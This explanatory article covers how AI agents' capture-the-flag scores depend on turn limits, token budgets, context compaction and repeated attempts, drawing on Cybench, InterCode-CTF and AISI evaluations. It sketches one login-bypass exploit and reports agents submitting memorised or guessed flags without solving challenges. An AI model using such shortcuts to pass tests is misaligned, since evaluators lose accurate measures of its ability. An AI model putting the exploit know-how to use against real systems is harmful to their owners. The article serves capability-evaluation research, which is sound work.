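# How capture-the-flag success rates change with AI agents' turn limits and token budgets

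## Capture-the-flag agents, turns and tokens

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking puzzle whose answer is a secret string of text called the flag. To get it, the solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a program, a website or a cipher. Universities, companies and governments run CTF competitions for human teams, and since 2023 AI researchers have used the challenges to measure the hacking skill of language models. The model works on a challenge as an agent. Software called a scaffold runs each command the model writes and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. This continues until the agent finds the flag or the evaluator stops it.

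Evaluators limit every test because model calls cost money and a stuck agent can go on indefinitely. An agent may therefore fail because it could not solve the challenge or because the evaluator stopped it too early. A score at a single budget cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have begun to vary the budget and measure how the success rate changes. The results depend partly on whether the budget limits turns, tokens or something else.

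### What a flag proves

Much of this research uses *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 challenges from four recent professional-level competitions. The challenges cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics, exploiting running programs, and miscellaneous tasks. *Cybench* measures a challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. InterCode-CTF, another common set, is far easier. Its challenges come from a contest for high-school students, and its authors took 3.5 minutes on average to solve each one.

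Scoring is a string comparison. The agent gets 1 if it submits the right flag and 0 otherwise, so no human or model has to judge the quality of the work. In a typical web challenge, the agent receives a copy of the server's source code with a dummy flag in it. The real flag exists only on the running server, so submitting it is normally evidence that the agent attacked the server successfully. But the agent might get the flag another way, for instance by finding a published solution online, which is why Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, filtered flags and known write-ups out of their agents' search results.

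Checking whether the submitted flag matches the correct one is simple and reliable, but it ignores partial progress. To credit partial progress, Al-Kaswan and colleagues had to break each challenge into checkpoints and have one model summarise the logs and another grade them. Their best pair of models agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is usable, but much less reliable than comparing two strings.

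### A challenge in four turns

Zhang and colleagues describe the agent's loop in three steps. At turn *t*, the model reads its memory and writes a response that contains an action, usually a shell command. The scaffold executes the action and collects the output. It then adds the response and the output to the memory, which the model reads at turn *t* + 1.

One of their challenges, MOTP, is a practice login page that requires a username, a password and several one-time codes. An agent that made no mistakes could finish it in four turns. On the first turn, it prints the file login.php and finds the username and password, both "admin". On the second, it prints google2fa.php, which checks the codes, and notices that the program compares them with PHP's loose equality operator. This operator converts values to a common type before comparing them, so the logical value "true" counts as equal to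 almost any code. On the third turn, the agent sends the practice server a login request with "true" in place of each code, and the reply contains the flag. On the fourth, it submits the flag.

Real agents work less directly than this. They misread files, mistype commands and repeat things that have already failed. They can also succeed without fully understanding the bug. When Zhang and colleagues split MOTP into five questions, GPT-4o failed to name the file with the faulty check but still retrieved the flag.

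A turn is one cycle of model output and environment response. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it almost the same way in *Setting Limits*, a documentation page for its open-source testing software, Inspect, as one call to the model that produces a message. Other researchers write "step" or "iteration", and the amount of work in each one can vary. The Cybench agent gets one shell command per turn, whereas in the set-up of Al-Kaswan and colleagues the model writes short Python programs, so a single step can chain several commands.

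### Runs and pass@k

A run is one attempt at one challenge from a fresh start. Al-Kaswan and colleagues restore the attacking machine to a clean snapshot after each run, because leftover files or passwords would help the agent in the next run.

Repeated runs matter because the same agent often solves a challenge in one run and fails it in another. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran two unnamed open models ten times on each of InterCode's 79 challenges for *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint exercise of government AI institutes. One model had mixed results on 57% of the challenges and the other on 49%.

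Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. If a single run solves a challenge with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a challenge that an agent solves one time in five has a pass@5 of about 67%. The usual estimate from n finished runs with s successes is 1 − C(n−s, k)/C(n, k), where the fraction is the share of possible k-run selections that contain no success. Pass@k must be calculated for each challenge and then averaged, because agents with the same single-run average can have different pass@k. For example, two agents could both average 20% on single runs, but the pass@5 would be 67% for one that solves every challenge a fifth of the time and 20% for one that always solves the same fifth of the challenges and never the rest.

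Five runs can also use up to five times the budget of one. *CT0* (2026), which presents a security model, therefore argues that a best-of-k score and a single-run score at a fixed budget cannot be plotted on the same axis, and that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". One remedy is to fix the total budget and divide it among the runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one run at full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it each. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the ten short runs did slightly better at a total of 10 million tokens (72% against 66%). They did not repeat this comparison on CTFs.

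### What evaluators cap

Inspect lets an evaluator cap turns, tokens, clock time or dollars. It can also cap messages, which differ from turns because the model's command and the tool's reply count as separate messages. A run that hits a cap still gets a score, which is nearly always "incorrect", according to AISI's documentation.

Evaluators combine several kinds of limit. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 turns and one answer, so an agent that submitted the dummy flag from its local files failed. *Capture the Flags* (2026), which tests agents on rewritten versions of known challenges, allows three submissions and 200,000 tokens per run. It also limits runs to 50 messages on InterCode but sets no message limit on Cybench. Al-Kaswan and colleagues stopped their agents after 60 steps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measures success against dollars spent and against the number of tool calls. Outside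 security, McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per run, which is effectively no limit.

Some runs that end at their token cap need a larger budget, but others would fail anyway. AISI found that no model could complete its simulated attack on a corporate network, about 20 hours' work for a human expert, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Seah and colleagues tested two models on Cybench with 2.5 million tokens per run. One hit the cap in about 81% of its failures, and the other in only 19%, mostly because it gave up first. Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens barely changed the first model's success rate, because the model used the extra tokens for more repetition. In its logs, it often repeated the same command or restated the same plan.

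### From turns to tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Total tokens are all the tokens the model reads and writes during a run. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens, and most token budgets for CTF agents work the same way.

The input is where the count explodes. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold normally sends it the whole history again at every turn. Suppose that each turn adds c tokens of commands, reasoning and output. The model handles c tokens on the first turn, 2c on the second and nc on the nth. The run as a whole costs

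c + 2c + … + nc = c · n(n+1)/2.

The figures below are illustrative and take c = 1,000.

| Turns | History at the last turn (tokens) | Total tokens for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15,000 | 120,000 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 465,000 |
| 60 | 60,000 | 1.83 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | 5.05 million |
| 130 | 130,000 | 8.5 million |

Going from 30 turns to 100, a little more than a threefold increase, multiplies the tokens by almost eleven. In general, doubling the turns roughly quadruples the tokens, so doubling the tokens allows only about 41% more turns. The same results therefore look less steep when measured against tokens. If success rises by ten points with each doubling of turns, it rises by about five points with each doubling of tokens.

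The number of new tokens per turn also determines which limit stops the agent first. On InterCode, the 50-message limit in *Capture the Flags* allows about 24 turns if each turn makes one tool call. At 1,000 new tokens per turn, with earlier tokens counted again each turn, the 200,000-token budget runs out after 19 turns. The agent would reach the message limit first only if each turn added fewer than roughly 650 tokens.

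McFadyen and colleagues measured how turns convert to tokens in real runs, though for software engineering rather than CTFs. Published tests on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro set limits of 50 to 250 turns. In their own runs, agents had used about 473,000 total tokens by turn 50 and about 16 million by turn 250. That is 34 times the tokens for five times the turns, compared with 25 times under the formula, probably because later turns added more text than early ones. These figures work out to an average of 370 to 510 new tokens per turn, so 1,000 is on the high side for that kind of work, but total tokens still grow roughly with the square of the number of turns.

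A scaffold can avoid this growth by dropping older turns from the context. The 2024 Cybench agent kept only the opening prompt and its last three turns, with at most 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per call. Its 15 turns could therefore use at most 120,000 tokens, and each further turn would have added at most 8,000. Even with this design, the turn cap alone did not determine the token budget. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, often returned nothing within 2,000 output tokens, so Zhang and colleagues raised its output limit to 32,768, which increased the maximum for the same 15 turns to about 580,000 tokens.

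### What compaction changes

The history can only grow until it fills the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at one call. The run then has to end or drop part of the history. Al-Kaswan and colleagues accepted only models with windows of at least 250,000 tokens, because terminal output, plans and past actions accumulate over a CTF run. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 200 turns.

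Compaction is the usual way around the context window limit. When the history reaches a set size, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. The agent can no longer see anything the summary leaves out, so on turn 200 it may have to search again for a password it found on turn 40.

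With compaction, total token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns, rather than faster with each turn. The history climbs to 130,000 tokens, drops, and climbs again. If it drops to near zero each time, a turn uses about 65,000 tokens on average, and a budget of 50 million tokens allows roughly 770 turns. Without compaction, and with an unlimited context window, the same budget would allow about 315 turns at 1,000 new tokens each. These figures are again illustrative, and 770 is a little high because the task prompt and the summary stay in the history. If each drop ends at 20,000 tokens, the average turn uses 75,000 and the budget allows about 670 turns. Writing a summary also takes a model call, which Inspect does not count as a turn.

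This conversion lets us roughly compare budgets set in turns with those set in tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI, reports tests in which AISI stopped runs at 50 million tokens and the security firm Irregular stopped its own at 1,000 turns. At 65,000 tokens per turn, 1,000 turns come to 65 million tokens, so the two caps may have been similar. The true ratio depends on how much text each agent produced and how Irregular compacted its histories.

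Caching lowers the dollar cost of a run but not its token count. Model providers store the part of the history that they have already processed and charge less when the scaffold sends it again. In the example price list in Inspect's documentation, one model costs $2.00 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.10 per million tokens of cached input. In the 100-turn run above, 4.95 million of the 5.05 million tokens are re-read history. At those prices, they cost about 50 cents with caching and $9.90 without. An ordinary total-token budget still counts every re-read token in full.

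Some evaluators weight tokens by type instead. Inspect can count only output tokens, so the growing history doesn't use up the budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which does not test CTFs, counts a cached input token as a tenth of a fresh one and an output token as two. Its budget of 5 million tokens could in principle cover close to 50 million cached input tokens.

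## How success is plotted against budget

Once an evaluator has run an agent with a large budget, the logs also give its score at every smaller one, because they contain the number of tokens each run had used when it found the flag. McFadyen and colleagues turn these counts into a cumulative success curve. Each run i has its own curve S_i(t), which is 0 until the token count at which the run first succeeds and 1 from then on. A run that never succeeds stays at 0. The curve for the whole benchmark is the mean over all N runs:

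S(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

Here are five invented runs with a cap of 50 million tokens.

| Run | First success (tokens) | 1M | 2M | 5M | 10M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.5M | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 30M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | | **20%** | **40%** | **40%** | **60%** | **60%** | **80%** |

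The full plot is a staircase with four steps, each 20 percentage points high. AISI's suite has 71 CTF challenges with five runs on each, or 355 runs in total, so each solve raises the curve by only 0.28 points and the staircase looks smooth.

Run E stays in the denominator at every budget. If failed runs like E were excluded, the curve would reach 100% at 30 million tokens, and so would the curve of any agent that solved anything. The mean is a single-run success rate, not a pass@k. If A to E were five attempts at the same challenge, pass@5 would be 100% at 0.4 million tokens per run because one attempt had succeeded, but the curve is at 20%.

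### The log-linear form

AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. As a formula, this is

p = a + b · log2(B),

where p is the success rate in percent, B is the budget, b is the gain per doubling and a is the value of the line at a budget of one unit. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes 4.64 doublings, so b is 25/4.64, or about 5.4 points. With B in millions of tokens, a is about −0.4. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the same slope is about 18 points per tenfold increase.

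A line like this can only hold over a middle range. In the example, it falls below zero at budgets under about 1 million tokens and doesn't reach 100% until about 400 billion. Even within the range, the required budget grows quickly, and raising the success rate from 30% to 40% would take it from 50 million tokens to about 180 million. Measured curves can be nearly straight over this range because different challenges need very different numbers of tokens.

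Using a logarithmic axis affects whether a curve appears to have levelled off. In the same example, 2 million extra tokens add 5.4 points when the budget goes from 2 to 4 million, but only 0.3 points when it goes from 48 to 50 million. On a linear axis, the curve therefore flattens and seems to approach a ceiling, although each doubling of the budget still adds 5.4 points.

### Turns or tokens on the axis

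The slope also depends on whether the budget is in turns or tokens. With the full history sent again at every turn, n turns of c new tokens each use about c·n²/2 tokens, so the formula becomes

p = a + b · log2(c·n²/2) = [a + b · log2(c/2)] + 2b · log2(n).

The part in square brackets is a constant, so the gain per doubling of turns is 2b, twice the gain per doubling of tokens. If compaction holds the context at an average size W, the total is about W·n tokens and the formula is instead

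p = [a + b · log2(W)] + b · log2(n),

so the two gains are about equal.

The factor of two is accurate only for long runs. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) counts the fixed instructions and tool descriptions that the scaffold sends with every call as part of the input. If these come to S tokens and each turn adds m more, the total input over k turns is about kS + m·k(k−1)/2. The first term, which grows in proportion to the number of turns, dominates early in a run. With S at 10,000 and m at 1,000, going from 5 turns to 10 multiplies the input by 2.4, while going from 100 to 200 multiplies it by 3.7. The gain per doubling of turns would therefore be about 1.3 times the gain per doubling of tokens in the first case and 1.9 times in the second.

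A long run with compaction goes through both regimes, which can bend the curve for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. The next table assumes 1,000 new tokens per turn, compaction at 130,000 tokens that shrinks the history to almost nothing, and a success rate that rises five points with each doubling of tokens.

| Turns | Total tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2.1 million | 20% |
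| 130 | 8.5 million | 30% |
| 260 | 17 million | 35% |
| 520 | 34 million | 40% |

These points lie on a straight line when plotted against tokens, but when they are plotted against turns, the gain per doubling drops from ten percentage points to five at turn 130, when compaction starts. Someone who saw only the plot against turns might conclude that the agent was running out of ideas.

A plot's axis label therefore has to specify how tokens are counted. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation for a feature that gives Claude models a token allowance, describes a three-turn task that uses 19,000 tokens of the allowance, with each new token counted once. But the user's software sends about 20,800 input tokens over the three requests and the model writes 15,000, so an ordinary total-token count would be about 35,800. The gap widens with each additional turn. If the axis counts each token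 only once, or counts only output, doubling the turns roughly doubles the tokens from the start, and the factor of two disappears.

AISI plots the results of its own tests against total tokens and the results of Irregular's tests against turns, so equal slopes in the two plots would not mean equal gains from extra tokens.

### When a curve counts as flat

To measure how fast a curve is still rising when the test ends, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate y at the full budget with the rate at half of it:

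g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2).

Dividing the gain over the last doubling of the token budget by log10(2), about 0.301, gives g, the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the curve is log-linear, g is 3.32b, where b is the gain per doubling. A g below 1 is treated as a plateau, which means a gain of less than about 0.3 points over the second half of the budget.

This test is strict because a model counts as having reached a plateau only if it has at most one solve in the second half of the budget, which runs from 25 to 50 million tokens on the 71 CTF challenges. One such solve in 355 runs gives a g of 0.94, and two give 1.87. All ten models that AISI tested were above the threshold.

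Whether a model appears to have reached a plateau depends on so few solves that luck plays a large part. If late solves occur independently, a model that averages three per 355 runs (a true g of 2.8) will still have none or one about 20% of the time, and so appear to have reached a plateau. A model that averages one, which belongs just under the threshold, will have two or more about 26% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues call the threshold a descriptive convention, and it is best to treat it as one, because the difference between a g of 0.9 and a g of 1.9 could be due to chance.

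Smaller tests are even more erratic. The five invented runs above have a g of 66, entirely because of run D. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, gives partial credit for each of 32 steps, and each model made five runs. One extra step in one run adds 0.625 points to the average and gives a g of about 2.1, so a plateau there requires that the average not rise at all.

Whether a curve meets the threshold for a plateau also depends on the axis. When the scaffold resends the full history each turn, total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a slope of 0.7 points per tenfold increase in tokens equals 1.4 points per tenfold increase in turns. The same runs would count as a plateau when plotted against tokens and as continued growth when plotted against turns.

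If a curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes. A flat curve does not prove that the agent has reached its limit, because g covers only the last doubling of the budget. If the easiest remaining challenge needs 100 million tokens, the curve will be flat from 25 to 50 million and rise again later.

### Why a curve goes flat

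The most obvious explanation is that the model has stopped making progress and is repeating failed commands or returning to a wrong idea. How the failed runs end is good evidence for this. When McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether each answer was right, 68.7% of runs on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro succeeded. Another 31.0% ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and only 0.3% used up the 30 million tokens. A higher cap would have helped almost none of the failed runs. On TerminalBench, 13.2% of runs used up their tokens, more than a third of all failures, and the curves of all six models were still rising at the cap. They do not give this breakdown for the CTFs.

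These repeated answers also partly reflect the evaluators' software, which ended a run when a second, smaller model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. The run ended even if the model would have tried something new after a fourth identical answer.

A curve can also go flat because the benchmark has no unsolved tasks left. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly 100% of the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber challenges, which take a human up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget could improve that result very little, and the flat curve doesn't show how the models would do on harder tasks. Faulty tasks can also flatten a curve below 100%. McFadyen and colleagues left out 3 of TerminalBench's 89 tasks because the scoring software did not reliably return a score. If no agent could have passed those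 three, including them would have capped the success rate at about 97%.

The height of the curve can often distinguish between these two explanations, which the measure g cannot. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview both reached a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues think this was probably because Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed a large share of the steps.

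The remaining possibility is that some other limit ended the runs. The cumulative curve counts a stopped run as a failure at every larger budget, whatever stopped it. Without compaction, for instance, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its context per turn fills a 200,000-token window at turn 200, which ends the run after about 20 million total tokens. If the budget cap is 50 million, the curve will be flat from 20 million onwards, however capable the model is.

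A similar effect may have influenced a result in *Beyond Success Rate*, which tests agents on Cybench and on BOTS v1, a set of questions about security logs. On BOTS v1, doubling the dollar cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the score of DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model, only from 73.0% to 73.9%. But the runs also had a limit of 250 messages, which stopped 8 of 93 runs at the lower cap and 14 of 93 at the higher one. The message limit may partly explain why the score rose so little.

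Readers often can't check whether a limit on tokens, time or turns flattened a curve. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the benchmarks they used and found that 42 reported no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no turn cap. Some of those evaluations may have had no such limits to report. In their own main experiment, they repeated any run in which a single model call hit the 90-minute timeout, so that timeouts could not flatten the curves.

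### Replaying old runs or starting new ones

The cumulative curve uses retrospective caps. The evaluator runs each agent at the largest budget, then counts only the solves that fall within each smaller budget. The alternative, a prospective cap, requires new runs at each budget.

Replaying the original runs requires no new ones and gives more precise comparisons. Suppose an agent solves about half of 355 runs and doubling its budget adds three points. With two separate sets of runs, luck affects both scores, and the standard error of the difference can be as large as 3.8 points, which is more than the gain. A replay scores the same runs at both budgets, so the difference is the share of runs that succeeded in the second half of the larger budget. Its standard error is at most about 0.9 points if the runs are independent.

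The two BOTS results for DeepSeek v4 Flash came from separate sets of runs. *Beyond Success Rate* gives a 95% interval of −4.9 to +6.9 points for the difference between them, which is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or some harm.

A replay can only estimate results for budgets up to the original cap. In the same work, DeepSeek v4 Pro gained exactly zero on Cybench when its budget rose above $0.80, but the evaluators had capped its original runs at $0.75, so there was nothing above $0.80 to replay. A retrospective curve also can't fall as the budget grows, because a task solved at a small budget counts as solved at every larger one. Only new runs could show whether a larger budget makes an agent careless or encourages it to start on an overambitious plan.

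This hardly matters for an agent that doesn't know its budget, because nothing it reads depends on the cap. Until the point where a smaller budget would have run out, it behaves as it would have under that budget. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* did not know their token or dollar limits.

An agent told its budget can plan around it. Anthropic's task budgets give the model a running countdown, which it uses to pace itself. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may decline the task, attempt only part of it or stop early. Replaying the first 2 million tokens of a 50-million-token run would not capture these changes in behavior. It could underestimate success at 2 million tokens, because an agent given that budget might have gone straight for the most likely weakness, or overestimate it, because the agent might have refused to start.

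*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how telling a web-search agent its remaining budget affects its accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered hard research questions with limits on how often it could use its search tool and its page-reading tool. Without budget information, it answered 10.3% correctly with 10 uses of each tool, 10.5% with 30 and 12.6% with 100. With 100 allowed, it averaged only about 14 searches and 1 or 2 page visits, because it stopped when it judged that it had an answer or was stuck. When the scaffold reported the remaining budget after every tool call, the model scored 12.8% with 10 uses and 14.6% with 100. Its accuracy also kept rising at larger budgets, where the curve without budget information was flat.

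The differences are only two or three points, and the scaffold also added advice on how to use the tools at each budget level, so knowledge of the budget may not explain all of the gain. Still, the result makes a flat curve harder to interpret, because the uninformed agent stopped too soon, with tool calls left, even though the model could do better.

Agents can leave much of their budget unused even when they know how much remains. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents could check their remaining tokens, computing resources and time at any point. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

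## Chat models given 1 to 30 turns

The first experiments with turn limits used chat models, which answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) gave seven language models either one turn or up to ten. The tasks were ordinary programming work rather than hacking, with 200 file-handling jobs in a Linux shell and 1,034 questions that required an SQL database query. Each run continued until the answer was right or the turns ran out. These are the success rates of four of the models.

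| Model | SQL, 1 turn | SQL, up to 10 turns | Shell, 1 turn | Shell, up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 73.7% | 34.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.5% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 46.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.6% | 6.3% | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| StarChat-16B | 8.9% | 9.7% | 17.7% | 23.7% |

On the SQL questions, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had similarly low success rates after one turn, but GPT-4 was 26 points ahead after ten. A model has to explore the database to find out what it contains, so its first query is largely a guess, and GPT-4 used the later turns much better. StarChat, a small open model, gained less than one point from nine more turns. Extra turns also allowed more guesses, because a wrong answer only used up a turn and the software ended the run at the first correct one.

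Success rates levelled off before the tenth turn. Yang and colleagues found that in late turns, models repeated earlier actions, ignored recent output or persisted with an approach that wasn't working. They suspected that longer histories made it harder for the models to identify relevant information.

### GPT-4 on InterCode-CTF

In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues then used the same software to build InterCode-CTF from 100 challenges in picoCTF, the high-school contest. GPT-4 solved 40 of them with a limit of 10 turns. It solved 20 of the 33 challenges in general skills, but only 7 of 27 in reverse engineering and none of the 4 that involve exploiting running programs. GPT-3.5 and two open models could not write commands in the required format consistently enough to produce a score.

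Yang and colleagues report that all 40 solves came on the third or fourth turn. A limit of four turns would therefore have given the same score. The 60 failed runs each continued for another six turns without finding a flag. GPT-4 tended to repeat its commands with small adjustments when it should have tried another approach.

The pattern is suspiciously regular. The average solve took 3.9 turns, so if every solve took three or four, about 36 of the 40 came on the fourth turn. But the paper's opening example run takes six actions, including submitting a correct flag. Perhaps that run was not one of the 40, or turns were counted differently. Finishing in three or four turns is still credible as a rough description, since a typical easy challenge needs a look at the files, one or two commands and a submission.

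GPT-4 may have stalled partly because it could see only its most recent commands. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research rebuilt the InterCode agent. Their version saw only its last five commands, with at most 500 characters of output from each. If the 2023 agent had the same limits, then by turn seven GPT-4 could no longer see its first command and might have tried it again.

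### Fifteen turns on Cybench

Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 turns on Cybench's much harder challenges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most, 17.5% (7 of 40), followed by GPT-4o with 12.5%. Claude 3 Opus and the reasoning model o1-preview solved 10% each, and the other four models between 5% and 7.5%. Between them, the models solved 73% of the challenges that had taken the first human team 11 minutes or less, and none that had taken longer.

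That sharp boundary could reflect the models' ability or the 15-turn limit, and Zhang and colleagues did not test other limits. Their closest test was a second set of runs, in which they split each challenge into questions and allowed five turns per question. MOTP, the login challenge with five questions, therefore allowed up to 25 turns. The questions also served as hints, so an agent short of turns should have benefited from both the extra turns and the hints.

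Four models captured more flags than before, three captured fewer and o1-preview stayed at 10%. GPT-4o's success rate rose to 17.5%, and it solved a challenge that had taken humans 52 minutes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 15%. Each challenge counts for 2.5 percentage points, so most of these changes amount to one or two challenges. The results provide little evidence that a shortage of turns was the main obstacle, although an agent could not save unused turns from an easy question for a harder one.

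### From 10 turns to 30 at Palisade

In September 2024, a more elaborate agent called EnIGMA, with special tools for interactive programs, solved 72 of InterCode-CTF's 100 challenges. The experiments did not vary the turn limit. Three months later, Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85 with a simpler agent and a limit of 30 turns. They had dropped 15 challenges, mostly because these relied on web resources that were no longer available. Even if all 15 count as failures, their agent solved 81% of the original set.

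In early runs by Turtayev and colleagues, agents often found the flag but had no turn left to submit it. The researchers first raised the limit from 10 turns to 12, then to 30 for the final agent. In this agent, GPT-4o wrote a thought and then a command at each turn, and o1-preview wrote a plan once, before turn 12. The agent had five attempts at each challenge. It solved 81 challenges with a limit of 30 turns and 77 with a limit of 10, a difference of 4.7 percentage points, or about 3 points per doubling of turns. These results count a challenge as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded (pass@5), so they are weak evidence of how much a single run would gain.

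The extra turns may not account for all of this small gain. Unless Turtayev and colleagues moved the planning step, the 10-turn agent stopped before reaching it and so had no plan. With 30 turns but no plan, the agent solved 78 challenges. If the 10-turn agent also lacked a plan, the 20 extra turns added only one challenge, and the plan added the other three.

More turns could have added at most eight solves in any case, because the agent had already solved 77 of the 85 challenges. It often needed only one or two turns, and some of those quick solves may not have required any hacking. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Their GPT-3.5 agent, when stuck, sometimes submitted the flag of a different challenge, which suggests that part of the benchmark was in its training data. Flags that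 a model can guess or remember raise the success rate at low turn limits and leave fewer challenges to solve in later turns.

In these tests, fresh attempts helped more than allowing more turns per attempt. With the rebuilt 2023 agent, limited to 10 turns per attempt, going from one attempt to ten raised GPT-4 from 40 solves to 53 and GPT-4o from 26 to 43. The comparison favours fresh attempts, because the old agent had much more room to improve and because ten attempts multiplied the maximum number of turns by ten, while longer attempts only tripled it.

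### Two loops, one model

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) varied turns and attempts separately. It reviewed seven earlier evaluations and found that only two had varied the number of turns. These were InterCode and a test of OpenAI's o1 by the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, which allowed up to 100 turns.

They describe an agent as two nested loops. The inner loop is a single run of up to N turns. If it ends without a flag, the outer loop clears the history and starts a new run, up to k runs in all. With N at 20 and k at 10, the agent has up to 200 turns at a challenge, but its history never covers more than 20. The outer loop requires a target that the attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own machine. If a login page locks the account after several wrong passwords, k is 1 and only N can be increased.

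Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open chat model from Alibaba, on 36 InterCode-CTF challenges, all of Cybench, and NYU CTF, a set of 200 challenges from a university competition. They removed the scaffold's option to give up, so the agent could not end a run early. Their average counts of failed challenges give the following single-run success rates.

| Benchmark | Challenges | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 30 |
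|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 36 | 48.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% |
| NYU CTF | 200 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 6.3% |

On InterCode-CTF, raising the limit from 10 to 20 turns added 6.9 points, and raising it from 20 to 30 added 3.1. Wei and colleagues call this diminishing returns, and the gain per turn did fall by more than half. The gain per doubling fell less, from 6.9 points to 5.2, because going from 20 to 30 turns is only 0.58 of a doubling. Extra turns helped little on the harder sets. With the limit tripled, models solved 1.7 more challenges out of 200 on NYU CTF and 0.5 more out of 40 on Cybench.

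### What happened in the extra turns

Wei and colleagues sorted the failed runs by how they ended. The table gives the average number of challenges in each group.

| How the run failed | InterCode, N = 10 | InterCode, N = 30 | NYU, N = 10 | NYU, N = 30 | Cybench, N = 10 | Cybench, N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of turns | 11.8 | 4.5 | 131.2 | 72.5 | 25.5 | 12.6 |
| Repeated itself until the limit | 1.2 | 1.0 | 33.8 | 21.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
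| Overflowed the context window | 3.7 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 31.5 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Wrote in an unreadable format | 0.6 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 60.5 | 5.8 | 14.7 |
| Wrong flag or other | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| All failures | 18.7 | 15.1 | 194.9 | 193.2 | 38.0 | 37.5 |

Far fewer runs ended for lack of turns when the limit was 30 instead of 10. On InterCode-CTF, the number of challenges that ended this way fell by 7.3, and the number solved rose by about half as much, 3.6. On NYU CTF, the number that ran out of turns fell by 58.7 but the number solved rose by only 1.7, because nearly all the runs that no longer ran out of turns failed in some other way.

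One obstacle was repetition. Wei and colleagues count a run as stuck if the agent gave the same response in each of its last five turns before the limit. In their example, the limit was 60 turns, and the agent repeated the same analysis of the same memory addresses from the fifth turn until the end. Each reply could contain at most 1,024 tokens, so the long list of addresses may have filled the reply before the agent reached a command. Without a new command, the agent received no new output that could change its next reply.

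The example may also have been impossible to solve. Turtayev and colleagues excluded this challenge because it depended on an unavailable online resource. Wei and colleagues kept it, along with four others that Turtayev and colleagues had dropped for the same reason. If the resources were unavailable to both groups, the models could not have found those flags in any number of turns, and each of the five challenges included in the 36 test challenges would lower the highest success rate the InterCode curve could reach.

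By this count, loops did not become more common as N grew. On NYU CTF, they made up 17% of failures at 10 turns and 11% at 30. But the definition excludes agents that repeat a command with small changes, as GPT-4 did in 2023. Such agents would probably appear in the table as having run out of turns.

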